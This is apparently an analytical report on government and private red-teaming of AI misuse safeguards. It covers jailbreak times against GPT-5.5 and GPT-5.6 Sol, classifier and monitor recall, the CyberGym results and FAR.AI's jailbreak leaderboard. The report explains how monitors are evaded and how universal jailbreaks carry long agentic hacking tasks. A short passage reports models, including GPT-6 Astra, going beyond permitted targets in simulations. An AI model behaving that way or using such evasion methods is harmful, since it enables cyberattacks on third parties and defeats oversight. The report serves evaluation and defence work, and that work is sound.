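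Anthropic similarly warned in its safeguards report that results from red teaming earlier classifiers did not guarantee that the deployed system would be as robust. The deployed classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to get past.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to compare versions by the number of serious vulnerabilities testers found per query. A vulnerability counted as serious if it let testers get answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 queries to the single classifier that replaced them, so the rate fell by about half.

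With so few vulnerabilities, that drop could be due to chance. If the two systems had been equally weak, with vulnerabilities turning up at the same rate per query, the newer system would still have had two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time. The models behind the classifiers also differed, although the researchers thought this had little effect.

In the cheaper two-stage version, the testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the single classifier. But they found them faster, in 33 hours on average, so the new version looks weaker by that measure. Anthropic had also changed the questions and the testers' pay, either of which could have affected the results.

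A different measure, the share of time that a working jailbreak is publicly known, may suit a system that its developer keeps repairing. In its safeguards report, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly known and still working at most about 10–20% of the time. For example, if people published a new one every 50 days and Anthropic took five days to block each, one would be available 10% of the time. A developer can improve its result by making jailbreaks rarer or by fixing them faster. The measure leaves out jailbreaks that their finders keep secret, and Anthropic's figure was only a prediction.

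### The companies' accounts and the institutes' own

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the public record of this work. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), is only a few paragraphs long. In it, AISI confirmed that both companies had given it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and referred readers to the companies' websites for more. AISI did not report the number of jailbreaks, rounds or hours.

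CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did much the same in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which says that CAISI's joint research with AISI led to concrete security improvements. It contains no figures and also refers readers to the two companies.

In December, AISI's director, Beaumont, wrote that the institute's biosecurity red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new universal jailbreaks. This is consistent with OpenAI's count of more than a dozen reports, but outsiders can't check the total because Anthropic published no count.

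The institutes' posts support the companies on some points. AISI confirmed the unusual access. It also welcomed both companies' accounts and linked to them, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought they were seriously misleading. The companies also disclosed unflattering findings that they had no obvious reason to invent, such as seven universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards and one at Anthropic that a simple patch couldn't address.

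The companies' claims about how well the repairs worked deserve more caution. AISI's favourable view of OpenAI's safeguards is important evidence, but it appears in OpenAI's post, in OpenAI's words, and AISI did not repeat it in its own post. AISI also did not publish results from retesting the patches at either company.

Press coverage added little independent evidence because journalists were working from the same posts. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reversed one detail, reporting that OpenAI's engineers at first thought the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities were useless to attackers. OpenAI had written that CAISI thought this.

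Neither the companies nor the institutes said in their accounts of the collaborations how many hours AISI spent on each round, or how many universal jailbreaks it found in the last one. Those figures would have shown much more clearly whether the safeguards were getting harder to break. OpenAI left details that could help attackers out of its system card, and Anthropic removed similar material from its safeguards report. There are good reasons to keep such details secret, but an attacker would gain very little from knowing the hours spent or the number of jailbreaks found.

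## GPT-5.5: a jailbreak in six hours and a fix that was not verified

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards so far. Before the release, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the safeguards meant to stop people from using the model for hacking. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

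This account comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarise AISI's post on the model, and their descriptions of the jailbreak largely match OpenAI's.

### The safeguards under test

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" cyber capability, which it defines as the ability to remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as help with stealing passwords. It backed this up with a classifier, a monitor and account enforcement, as in its biology safeguards.

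OpenAI let verified defenders, such as security professionals, apply for access with fewer restrictions. For everyone else, it added blocks on using agents to search for software flaws at scale and on combining several flaws into one attack.

By one measure, GPT-5.5 left more violations for the monitor to catch than GPT-5.4 did. On difficult examples that included real conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 itself followed the cyber policy 92.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5.4, so its failure rate was twice as high. The two models scored about the same on artificial examples. OpenAI had tried to make GPT-5.5 refuse fewer legitimate requests, which may explain the drop, though the company did not say so.

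### Every query OpenAI supplied

The jailbreak got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI gave AISI, including in what OpenAI called "multi-turn agentic settings", where the model works through a task over several exchanges. Success in these settings is more serious because each exchange gives the monitor another chance to detect the misuse. The Indian Express understated the result by describing it as "hacking tips".

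OpenAI did not publish the queries or say how many there were or who wrote them. The number matters because a jailbreak that works on every query in a small test could still fail on many others. If it works on all *n* queries drawn at random from a larger set, the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of that set where it fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This bound is 39% for six queries, the number OpenAI used in a similar exercise that winter, and 3% for 100 queries.

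OpenAI chose the queries, but that matters less because the safeguards failed on every one. If the safeguards had held, readers could have suspected that the company had picked requests its monitor was good at catching. OpenAI also can't easily argue that the answers were harmless, because it had classed the requests as malicious.

The testers' access is less clear. OpenAI gave AISI two versions of the model, one representative of the planned launch version and one that refused fewer cyber requests. But it listed both under AISI's capability tests and did not say which version the safeguard testers attacked. It also did not say whether those testers could read the monitor's reasoning, as AISI's testers could in 2025. The six-hour figure may therefore come from grey-box testing, and it is a single measurement.

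### What OpenAI claimed and what AISI could confirm

After AISI reported the jailbreak, OpenAI made several updates to the safeguards and gave the institute a version to test. OpenAI wrote that because of "a configuration issue in the version provided", AISI could not verify how effective the final configuration was. OpenAI did not say what the issue was or whether there had been time to send a corrected version before the release.

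The Decoder reported that the issue was in the "deployed version", which suggests that the public product was faulty, but OpenAI referred only to the version AISI received. The public product may have been configured correctly, but AISI had not been able to confirm that its safeguards worked.

OpenAI's most confident statement about the released system is in the next subsection of the card, where it wrote that the safeguards it launched with stopped "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns". These campaigns were external red-teaming exercises, which OpenAI described separately from AISI's test. OpenAI did not say that the safeguards also stopped AISI's jailbreak, though a hurried reader could easily take the sentence that way.

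OpenAI probably tested the updated safeguards against AISI's jailbreak, since that attack prompted the changes, but it published no result. Its statement about the other campaigns covers only "verified" and "high-severity" jailbreaks, and OpenAI did not say who verified them, how many there were or how long the testers worked.

After the updates, AISI's jailbreak may have stopped working entirely, worked only on some queries, or needed only a small change to work again. AISI could probably have rerun the original quickly, but a full retest would also have meant looking for a new jailbreak, which might have taken another six hours or several weeks.

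Davies told the New York Times that after his team shares a problem with a company, the company will usually "try to fix it, report something back to us". That report describes what the company believes it has fixed, which remains the company's claim until someone outside it tests the new version. The claim may well be true, but the company has an interest in believing it, especially when a release is due.

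OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the problem. It stated in the card on release day that AISI had not verified the fix, and no law required OpenAI to publish this or to wait for a retest. But the disclosure also shows that OpenAI knew the fix was unverified when it released the model. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, had found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

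AISI later found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. These results don't show whether the April fix worked, because both the model and its safeguards had changed.

### Results for one version

AISI took six hours to jailbreak a version of GPT-5.5 with earlier safeguards. OpenAI changed those safeguards because of what AISI found, so the six-hour figure does not apply to the version the public received. The released version was much harder to break if the updates were good, but it may have been almost as easy if they blocked only the particular jailbreak AISI had reported.

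Even the released GPT-5.5 had different safeguards for different users and products, so the time needed to jailbreak it in one setup may not apply to another. Verified defenders faced fewer restrictions than ordinary users, and account enforcement varied between products. The day after the release, OpenAI added details to the card about safeguards for customers who build GPT-5.5 into their own products through its API. These customers can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

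The biology tests had the same problem. In early April, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model. It planned to repeat its tests on the released model and report any differences. OpenAI did not mention a plan to repeat AISI's test, and wrote only that it remained committed to working with the institute on safeguards.

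AISI's capability results for GPT-5.5 also differ between publications. According to OpenAI's card, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts and averaged 66.7% on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks. In AISI's own post, as reported by Digital Watch, the figures were two of ten and 71.4%. GPT-5.4's expert-task score was 52.4% in both, so AISI probably reran GPT-5.5 or tested a different version of it, rather than changing its scoring. Neither difference changes the conclusion that the model was very capable. A small change to the system can matter much more for a safeguard, because one changed setting may be enough to stop a jailbreak or let it through.

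The Decoder suggested, based on these results, that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution of restricting Mythos to a small group, because OpenAI had made a model about as capable available to the public. Restricting one model does achieve less if attackers can use another that is equally good. But the jailbreak is also an argument for restricting access, which is one of the few safeguards that a prompt can't bypass. Experts needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, and nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the fix.

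### Ten hours on GPT-5.3-Codex

AISI had tested OpenAI's cyber safeguards at least once before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, covers a programming model that was the first OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak for the model in about ten hours of manual work.

That jailbreak was less effective than the one for GPT-5.5. Its "pass@200" was 0.778 on a set of prohibited cyber requests that OpenAI supplied, which normally means that at least one of 200 tries succeeded for 77.8% of the requests. If the tries were independent and every request equally difficult, each try would have worked about 0.75% of the time (1 − 0.9925²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.778). At the other extreme, the jailbreak may have worked every time on 77.8% of the requests and never on the rest. An attacker would find the second kind of jailbreak far more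 useful, because the first would take about 130 tries on average for each answer, and so many blocked attempts might well draw attention to the account.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | About 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Success on OpenAI's requests | 77.8% | 100% |
| Tries allowed per request | 200 | Not stated |
| Form of use | A single user message | Included multi-turn agentic use |
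| Result of retesting a fix | None reported | AISI could not verify the fix |

On these figures, GPT-5.5 looks easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.3-Codex, since AISI needed less time and got a better result. That is at least a reason to doubt that GPT-5.5's safeguards were much stronger. But the times aren't directly comparable. OpenAI may have supplied different requests for the two tests, and the testers may have had different access. Both models also had a classifier backed by a monitor, so what AISI learned in the first test may have saved it time in the second.

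OpenAI's own tests before the GPT-5.3-Codex release show how much the time needed to find a jailbreak depends on the testers and the success criterion. OpenAI asked outside red teamers for universal jailbreaks that worked consistently on all six of its sample requests, and counted those that worked on at least four as partial. In 1,375 hours, they found six complete jailbreaks and 14 partial ones, an average of one complete jailbreak every 229 hours. AISI's ten hours looks about 23 times as fast, but its jailbreak might have counted only as partial, because its 77.8% success rate falls between four and five out of six. The red teamers found a jailbreak of either kind every 69 hours on average.

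The groups also worked on earlier models, and OpenAI changed the monitor several times during their work. OpenAI noticed that the more skilled groups succeeded sooner, while less skilled groups spent more time and reported no universal jailbreaks. An average over all the groups is therefore a poor estimate of how long a team like AISI's would need.

OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks from its own campaign were no reason to delay GPT-5.3-Codex and said it would fix them. It did not report any changes in response to AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI said that the final GPT-5.5 system blocked the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its campaigns. This was a stronger claim than it had made for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it published less evidence, leaving out the hours and the number of jailbreaks that it had given in February.

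OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking between the two, on 5 March. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains no AISI safeguard test, and the only outside cyber test it covers is the security company Irregular's test of the model's capabilities. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with AISI's results for GPT-5.4's cyber capabilities, so AISI did test those at some point. It may have tested the safeguards too, but neither company document gives a jailbreak time.

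The GPT-5.4 card helps to interpret the ten hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI explained there that it had looked for suspicious users of the earlier model and moved them to a less capable one. It began blocking individual messages, for some customers, only with GPT-5.4. Yet the version of GPT-5.3-Codex that AISI attacked had a monitor that blocked harmful and high-risk content. AISI therefore seems to have tested stricter safeguards than most users of GPT-5.3-Codex had, and getting prohibited help from the public version may have taken less than ten hours.

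## GPT-5.6 Sol: universal jailbreaks in every round

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-5.5. It is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable, followed by Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described the safeguards as the company's most robust yet. It also disclosed that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of its tests, often within hours.

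OpenAI also had four private red-teaming organisations attack the safeguards, and itself ran a large automated search for jailbreaks. By its own account, both efforts produced results more favourable to the company.

The private testers got access on 3 June. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, OpenAI began a preview for a "small group of trusted partners" on 26 June because the US government had asked it to delay the wider release. OpenAI did not give dates for AISI's rounds.

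### The safeguards AISI attacked

Sol was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at refusing ordinary malicious requests. OpenAI found that Sol followed the cyber policy 98.1% of the time on difficult examples from real conversations, compared with 92.8% for GPT-5.5.

This improvement hardly extended to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later compared several models on adversarial cyber prompts, with the safeguards outside the model turned off. GPT-5.5 refused 57% and Sol 59%, a difference well within the margin of error. Sol therefore depended heavily on those outside safeguards against a skilled attacker.

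Two topical classifiers check every conversation with Sol, but they decide only whether it concerns cybersecurity or dangerous biology and chemistry. One is an updated version of the classifier from GPT-5.5, and the other is new and uses the model's internal activity. If either flags a conversation, the monitor sorts the answer by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high.

OpenAI also introduced activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the output to the user for a separate content check, then either resumes or ends the answer. OpenAI uses this for higher-risk cases on Sol and Terra, but not on Luna. It has to train the classifiers separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ.

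OpenAI tested the classifiers and the monitor together on difficult examples that experts had checked. The combined system caught 94.8% of the biology cases it should have caught (its recall), but only 80.6% of the cyber cases. The misses could have come from either the classifiers or the monitor. OpenAI wrote that the monitor alone performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5.

Checking both the user's prompt and the model's answer helped surprisingly little in the cyber tests. The prompt check caught 74.9% of cases and the answer check caught 79.8%. If the two checks had failed independently, at least one would have caught about 95% of cases (1 − 0.251 × 0.202). OpenAI did not define its overall figure of 80.6%, but it presumably counts cases that either check caught, since it is higher than both individual figures. If so, most cases that got past the answer check also got past the prompt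 check.

These examples came from real use, OpenAI's investigations and synthetic data. Testers who adapt their attacks to the system would probably get past it more often. OpenAI didn't publish the system's false-alarm rate, but it wrote that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Some of that activity is legitimate, and OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

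### What AISI found

AISI had extensive grey-box access. Its testers could read the monitor's chain of thought and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw the classifiers' labels as they worked. After each round, AISI reported its jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system.

Some of the jailbreaks supported long agentic tasks, including finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits (programs that take advantage of them). The jailbreaks also didn't appear to reduce the model's performance on public benchmarks of offensive hacking, though OpenAI didn't publish the benchmarks' names or the scores. Some jailbreaks had made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate, but OpenAI apparently couldn't rely on the same effect with Sol.

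Finding jailbreaks in every round is stronger evidence of weakness than finding one before any repairs. AISI attacked GPT-5.6 again after repairs and found more universal jailbreaks, whereas it had been unable to verify the fix for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's changes may have blocked every jailbreak AISI had reported, but AISI could still find new universal ones.

OpenAI did not say how many rounds AISI ran, how many jailbreaks it found in each, or what counted as success. "Often developed within hours" could mean two hours or twenty, and "often" implies some took longer. The jailbreaks may have become harder to find as the repairs accumulated, but OpenAI would have had a good reason to publish the figures if the last round had taken AISI several times as long as the first.

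The result covers only cyber requests. OpenAI did not report whether AISI tested GPT-5.6's biology safeguards.

OpenAI said that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that AISI reported. It did not say that it had succeeded with all of them or that AISI had confirmed the last set of fixes. It added that AISI expected further red teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

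OpenAI said it remained committed to testing the model further with AISI. On 25 August, the web version of the card still had the same wording and included no results from another round.

### Four private organisations

The private testers worked for more than a month with similar access. OpenAI gave them a test version that behaved like the product, along with the monitor's chain of thought and live classifier labels. It listed access to the exact policy wording only for AISI. The private testers combined human experts with automated methods, and many already had experience with earlier OpenAI models.

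A jailbreak had to produce prohibited output on multiple examples to count as universal. OpenAI graded the examples with separate criteria for cyber and biology, and used this test only as a first filter. It then tried the jailbreaks on longer hacking benchmarks, because its highest priority was blocking the ones that worked through a whole agentic task.

OpenAI wrote that it had mitigated all of the private testers' findings before launch. This is compatible with its less reassuring statement about AISI, because a company can fix everything one group reports while another group keeps finding new problems. OpenAI did not say how many universal jailbreaks the private testers found, how many hours they worked, or whether they tried to break the system again after the last fixes. As with the seven jailbreaks in ChatGPT Agent, readers can't tell whether new findings were becoming rarer by the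 end of testing.

### What the CyberGym figures measure

OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips for about a month.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. A task can involve hundreds of tool calls, in each of which the model runs a program or command, and the jailbreak has to get past the safeguards throughout. The score is the share of tasks an attacker could complete.

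| Jailbreak used | Safeguards | Tasks completed | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Blocking off | 83.6% | The model's ability |
| Yes | Blocking off | 83.0% | The ability that remains with the jailbreak |
| Yes | Early version, blocking on | 10.0% | How much an attacker could do with this jailbreak |
| Yes | After further mitigations | 0% | The same, after OpenAI had responded to this jailbreak |

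The difference between 83.6% and 83.0% shows that the jailbreak barely affected the model's performance. It doesn't show whether the jailbreak could get past the classifiers and the monitor, because OpenAI had turned off blocking for both measurements. The high score without a jailbreak also suggests that Sol's refusal training rarely stopped it from doing these tasks, so the test was mainly of the other layers.

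With the early safeguards on, the attacker completed 10.0% of tasks. Since the model could complete 83.0% under the same jailbreak when nothing blocked it, the safeguards stopped about 88% of the tasks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The safeguards may have blocked far fewer than 88% of individual steps. If every task took 200 tool calls and the safeguards were equally likely to block each one, the jailbreak would have got past them on 98.9% of calls (0.989²⁰⁰ is about 0.11, close to 10.0/83.0). An attacker who wanted only one short answer might then almost always have succeeded. The calls are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows how a jailbreak can do badly on CyberGym and still be useful for shorter requests.

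After further mitigations, the score for this jailbreak fell to 0%. OpenAI did not say how many tasks it used, so the true rate may be slightly above zero. More importantly, OpenAI had used this jailbreak to decide what to strengthen, so the score shows only that the repair worked against that attack. The repair may also have stopped some related attacks, but the score doesn't measure how many.

The search had also selected the best jailbreak against the old safeguards. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, the best jailbreak might have been one that previously came second or one the search had never tried. To find out, OpenAI would have had to repeat the search against the new version and report the highest score. It said that automated red teaming would continue after launch, but the card doesn't include results from a repeated search.

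AISI's findings are the clearest reason not to read 0% as a score for the whole system. AISI's experts often needed only hours to find jailbreaks that could support long agentic tasks. OpenAI did not publish CyberGym scores for those jailbreaks with blocking on, so it's unclear whether they would have beaten the automated search's 10.0%. It also did not say how much information its automated tools had about the safeguards, so comparing 700,000 GPU-hours with a few hours of expert work wouldn't be fair. Still, even with that much computing, the automated search seems to have missed jailbreaks that skilled people could find.

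### Why OpenAI released the model anyway

Despite AISI's results, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. It argued that serious cyberattacks require a long chain of successful steps, and that getting past one safeguard would not be enough. In its tests, Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI also thought wide access would help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers could use them.

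This is also why OpenAI worried more about universal jailbreaks than about single-task ones. It wrote that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that if each turn needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would grow exponentially.

That is true if a single block ruins the whole attempt. With a 50% chance of getting through each turn, an attacker would complete a 20-turn task about once in a million attempts. If the attacker could retry only the blocked turn, the task would take about 40 tries on average, and that number would grow only in proportion to the task's length. An attacker with a good universal jailbreak largely avoids the problem in both cases.

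During the preview, TheZvi guessed in *GPT-5.6*, a newsletter commentary, that this layered approach was robust for now. TheZvi argued that knowing about one weakness in some code is only part of an attack, so a developer can prevent most of the danger by stopping users from stringing the steps together. AISI's findings weaken this argument because some of its jailbreaks worked on long tasks, where the model strings steps together itself.

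OpenAI's point about well-defended targets is still correct, since a jailbreak can't give a user abilities the model doesn't have. But OpenAI also designed the safeguards to stop moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. These attackers could find help with finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits very useful. They are much less likely than AISI to find a universal jailbreak themselves, but someone else could give them one.

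Account enforcement might still catch such users, but OpenAI did not report whether AISI's jailbreaks would have triggered a review or whether enforcement was active during the tests.

### The card and the headlines

AISI's result was easy to miss in the card. OpenAI opened with a summary of the six most important things to know about the models' safety, which said its safeguard testing had been more intensive than for any earlier release. That summary mentioned external testers but not AISI's jailbreaks, which appear on page 77 of about 80.

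Press accounts gave the result more prominence but were less precise. Performance Golf headlined its 10 July news summary *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol may have security flaws similar to Anthropic's Fable model*. OpenAI had confirmed the jailbreaks, so "may have" is too weak, and "security flaws" could also mean a way for outsiders to break into OpenAI's systems or steal customers' data. The summary described the jailbreaks as relatively easy to discover, although it mentioned the testers' privileged access. But AISI's specialists had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards for over a year, and a task that takes them hours may be very hard for most other people.

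Callahan, writing for the site Forkast, went further and claimed that every agent built on GPT-5.6 inherits its ability to find vulnerabilities, "effectively democratizing access to exploit development workflows". Callahan confuses what the model can do with what its safeguards let people do. An ordinary user would first need a working jailbreak, and neither OpenAI nor AISI had published one.

OpenAI's main qualification was that real attackers would not have the live labels and other internal information it gave AISI. That is a good reason to expect outsiders to need longer, but OpenAI did not estimate how much longer.

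Government experts with inside access repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours, and expected to find more.

### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI kept the same safeguards when it updated Sol and Luna in ChatGPT on 6 August. OpenAI's document on the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), lists no new safeguard test by AISI in its contents.

OpenAI made bigger changes for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September and treated as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. It trained the model itself to resist jailbreaks much better. Astra refused far more of the adversarial cyber prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it refused 98.2% of those about severe biological misuse, compared with 10.3% for Sol. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol, because OpenAI had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to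 generate Astra's training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

Four private organisations tested Astra's safeguards with grey-box access, including feedback on which layer had blocked an attempt. They found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to get the model to do things the policy prohibits. OpenAI then checked how much of the model's hacking ability remained. This is a better result than OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6, but it shows only that the testers found no qualifying jailbreak in the time they had, and OpenAI did not say how many hours they spent.

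OpenAI's own searches during Astra's testing did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The company wrote that it had put mitigations in place and was still testing them. Its staff and automated tools had the advantage of access to the model's chain of thought and the internal policies. OpenAI estimated that one part of the automated work took 200,000 GPU-hours. That figure excludes the attacking models' computing, so it can't be compared directly with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6.

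The version of the Astra card online on 20 October reports no AISI test of the model's misuse safeguards. OpenAI listed AISI's work on Astra under alignment and monitorability, which concern the model's behaviour and how well people can oversee it. OpenAI did not say whether AISI had also tried to jailbreak the model.

AISI's other published work on these models doesn't supply the missing information. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI turned off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them. AISI had also disabled the classifiers for a test of GPT-5.6 Sol that began on 25 July, so neither test measured the safeguards. OpenAI reported that models went outside the permitted targets 19 times in the July test, twice with Sol.

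AISI's GPT-5.6 results are most relevant to two newer and cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI wrote when it released them on 22 September that they had the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. It may have improved the classifiers and the monitor since July, and the new models refuse more by themselves. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the adversarial cyber prompts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the safeguards around the new models have the same basic design as the ones AISI got past in every round.

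## Tests by outsiders without inside access

OpenAI argues that real attackers would find GPT-5.6 Sol harder to jailbreak than AISI did. Tests by people with ordinary access are one way to check this. The most systematic test comes from the nonprofit FAR.AI, which published a ranking of models' safeguards on 29 July 2026, nearly three weeks after Sol's public release. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol.

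### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The *AI Security Leaderboard* aimed to attack every company's model in the same way. Its researchers assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They adapted the techniques instead of copying them, because companies tend to patch well-known prompts. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so they tried 1,500 on each model. Software drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

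FAR.AI sent its attacks through each company's standard API, as any paying customer could. It used 72 requests in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 different requests, with the same cut-off, and used all 72 requests only for combinations that passed both screens. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%).

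| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

On the two weaker models, the expert's combinations succeeded far more often than random ones. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert's combinations were not tailored to any particular model.

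The dollar figures cover the API charges for the random search but not the work of building the toolkit, so they can't be converted into the expert hours that AISI reports. The search against Grok cost about $3,700, at $58 for each of 63 jailbreaks. The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, at 95% confidence, on the average cost of finding a jailbreak with this kind of search, not an amount that FAR.AI spent. An attacker who used a different method might pay much less.

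FAR.AI's claim that the cost varied "over a hundredfold" also compares two different measures. The $58 is spending divided by jailbreaks found, while the $14,200 is calculated for an attacker who confirms each find on about 100 requests. FAR.AI also calculated Grok's cost for that attacker, which was $102 to $206 in the four domains where the search succeeded. On that basis, the gap is roughly 70-fold to 140-fold, and the ranking of the models stays the same.

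FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstated one result by claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested". The full report required success in only one domain, and it lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### The exception for biology

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it found many for both in the other four domains. This is probably because both companies filtered biology requests much more heavily than the others. When FAR.AI sent the same requests without a jailbreak, both companies' systems rejected more than 80% of the biology requests before the model had written anything, but none of the cyber or explosives requests. Grok's system rejected about 39% of the chemical requests at that stage, and Gemini's rejected almost none.

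The grading may also help explain why FAR.AI found no jailbreaks in biology that met its threshold. FAR.AI used automated graders and checked them against people's judgement on 600 answers. The graders rarely counted a failure as a success (2.3% of the time), but they missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If they missed a third of every jailbreak's successful answers, one that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% needed. The misses probably weren't spread that evenly, since the graders passed ten biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed only 11% of real successes.

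FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. It cited work by Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that newer models lose hardly any of their ability when jailbroken. FAR.AI concluded that nobody should count on jailbroken answers being wrong.

### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI found universal jailbreaks for Sol in every round, while FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations produced none. AISI had inside access, but the two tests also differed in nearly every other way, so these results don't establish that access was the reason AISI succeeded.

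| | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Monitor's reasoning, policy text and live classifier labels | Standard API |
| Attacks | Developed against Sol by specialists | A fixed list, the same for every model |
| Requests | Cyber | Five domains, including cyber |
| Form of use | Included long agentic tasks | One message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups |
| Success criterion | Not published | At least 75% of 72 requests in a domain |
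| Version | Successive versions, with repairs between rounds | Public version, in the week of 13 July |

The difference in versions alone could explain some of the gap. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, so FAR.AI was attacking a system that had already benefited from AISI's work.

Adapting an attack to the target's responses probably matters more. FAR.AI excluded all methods that do this because they cost much more to run on this scale. AISI's specialists could see an attempt fail, work out why and try again. Outsiders can do this too, but with less information about each failure.

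FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, even though AISI had needed only six hours to develop one for an earlier version of that model's safeguards. A list of fixed attacks can separate badly defended models from well-defended ones but can't rank the well-defended ones, because they all score zero. FAR.AI therefore presents its test as a minimum standard and says that passing doesn't mean a model is secure.

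FAR.AI used only ordinary access for the leaderboard, but its staff may have known more about Anthropic's defences than most customers do. Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI, along with AISI and CAISI, for attacking versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

### Adapting the attack without more access

Outside tests with the same access can also give very different results depending on whether the attack adapts to the model's answers. *aiXamine* (2026), an academic comparison that uses only black-box access, scores models from 0 to 100 on how well they resist jailbreaks. GPT-5 scored 99 and 97 on two sets of direct jailbreaks, but 75 against an adaptive attack. Gemini 3 fell from 95 and 96 to 20. Claude 4.5 scored 96 against the adaptive attack, almost the same as on the direct jailbreaks.

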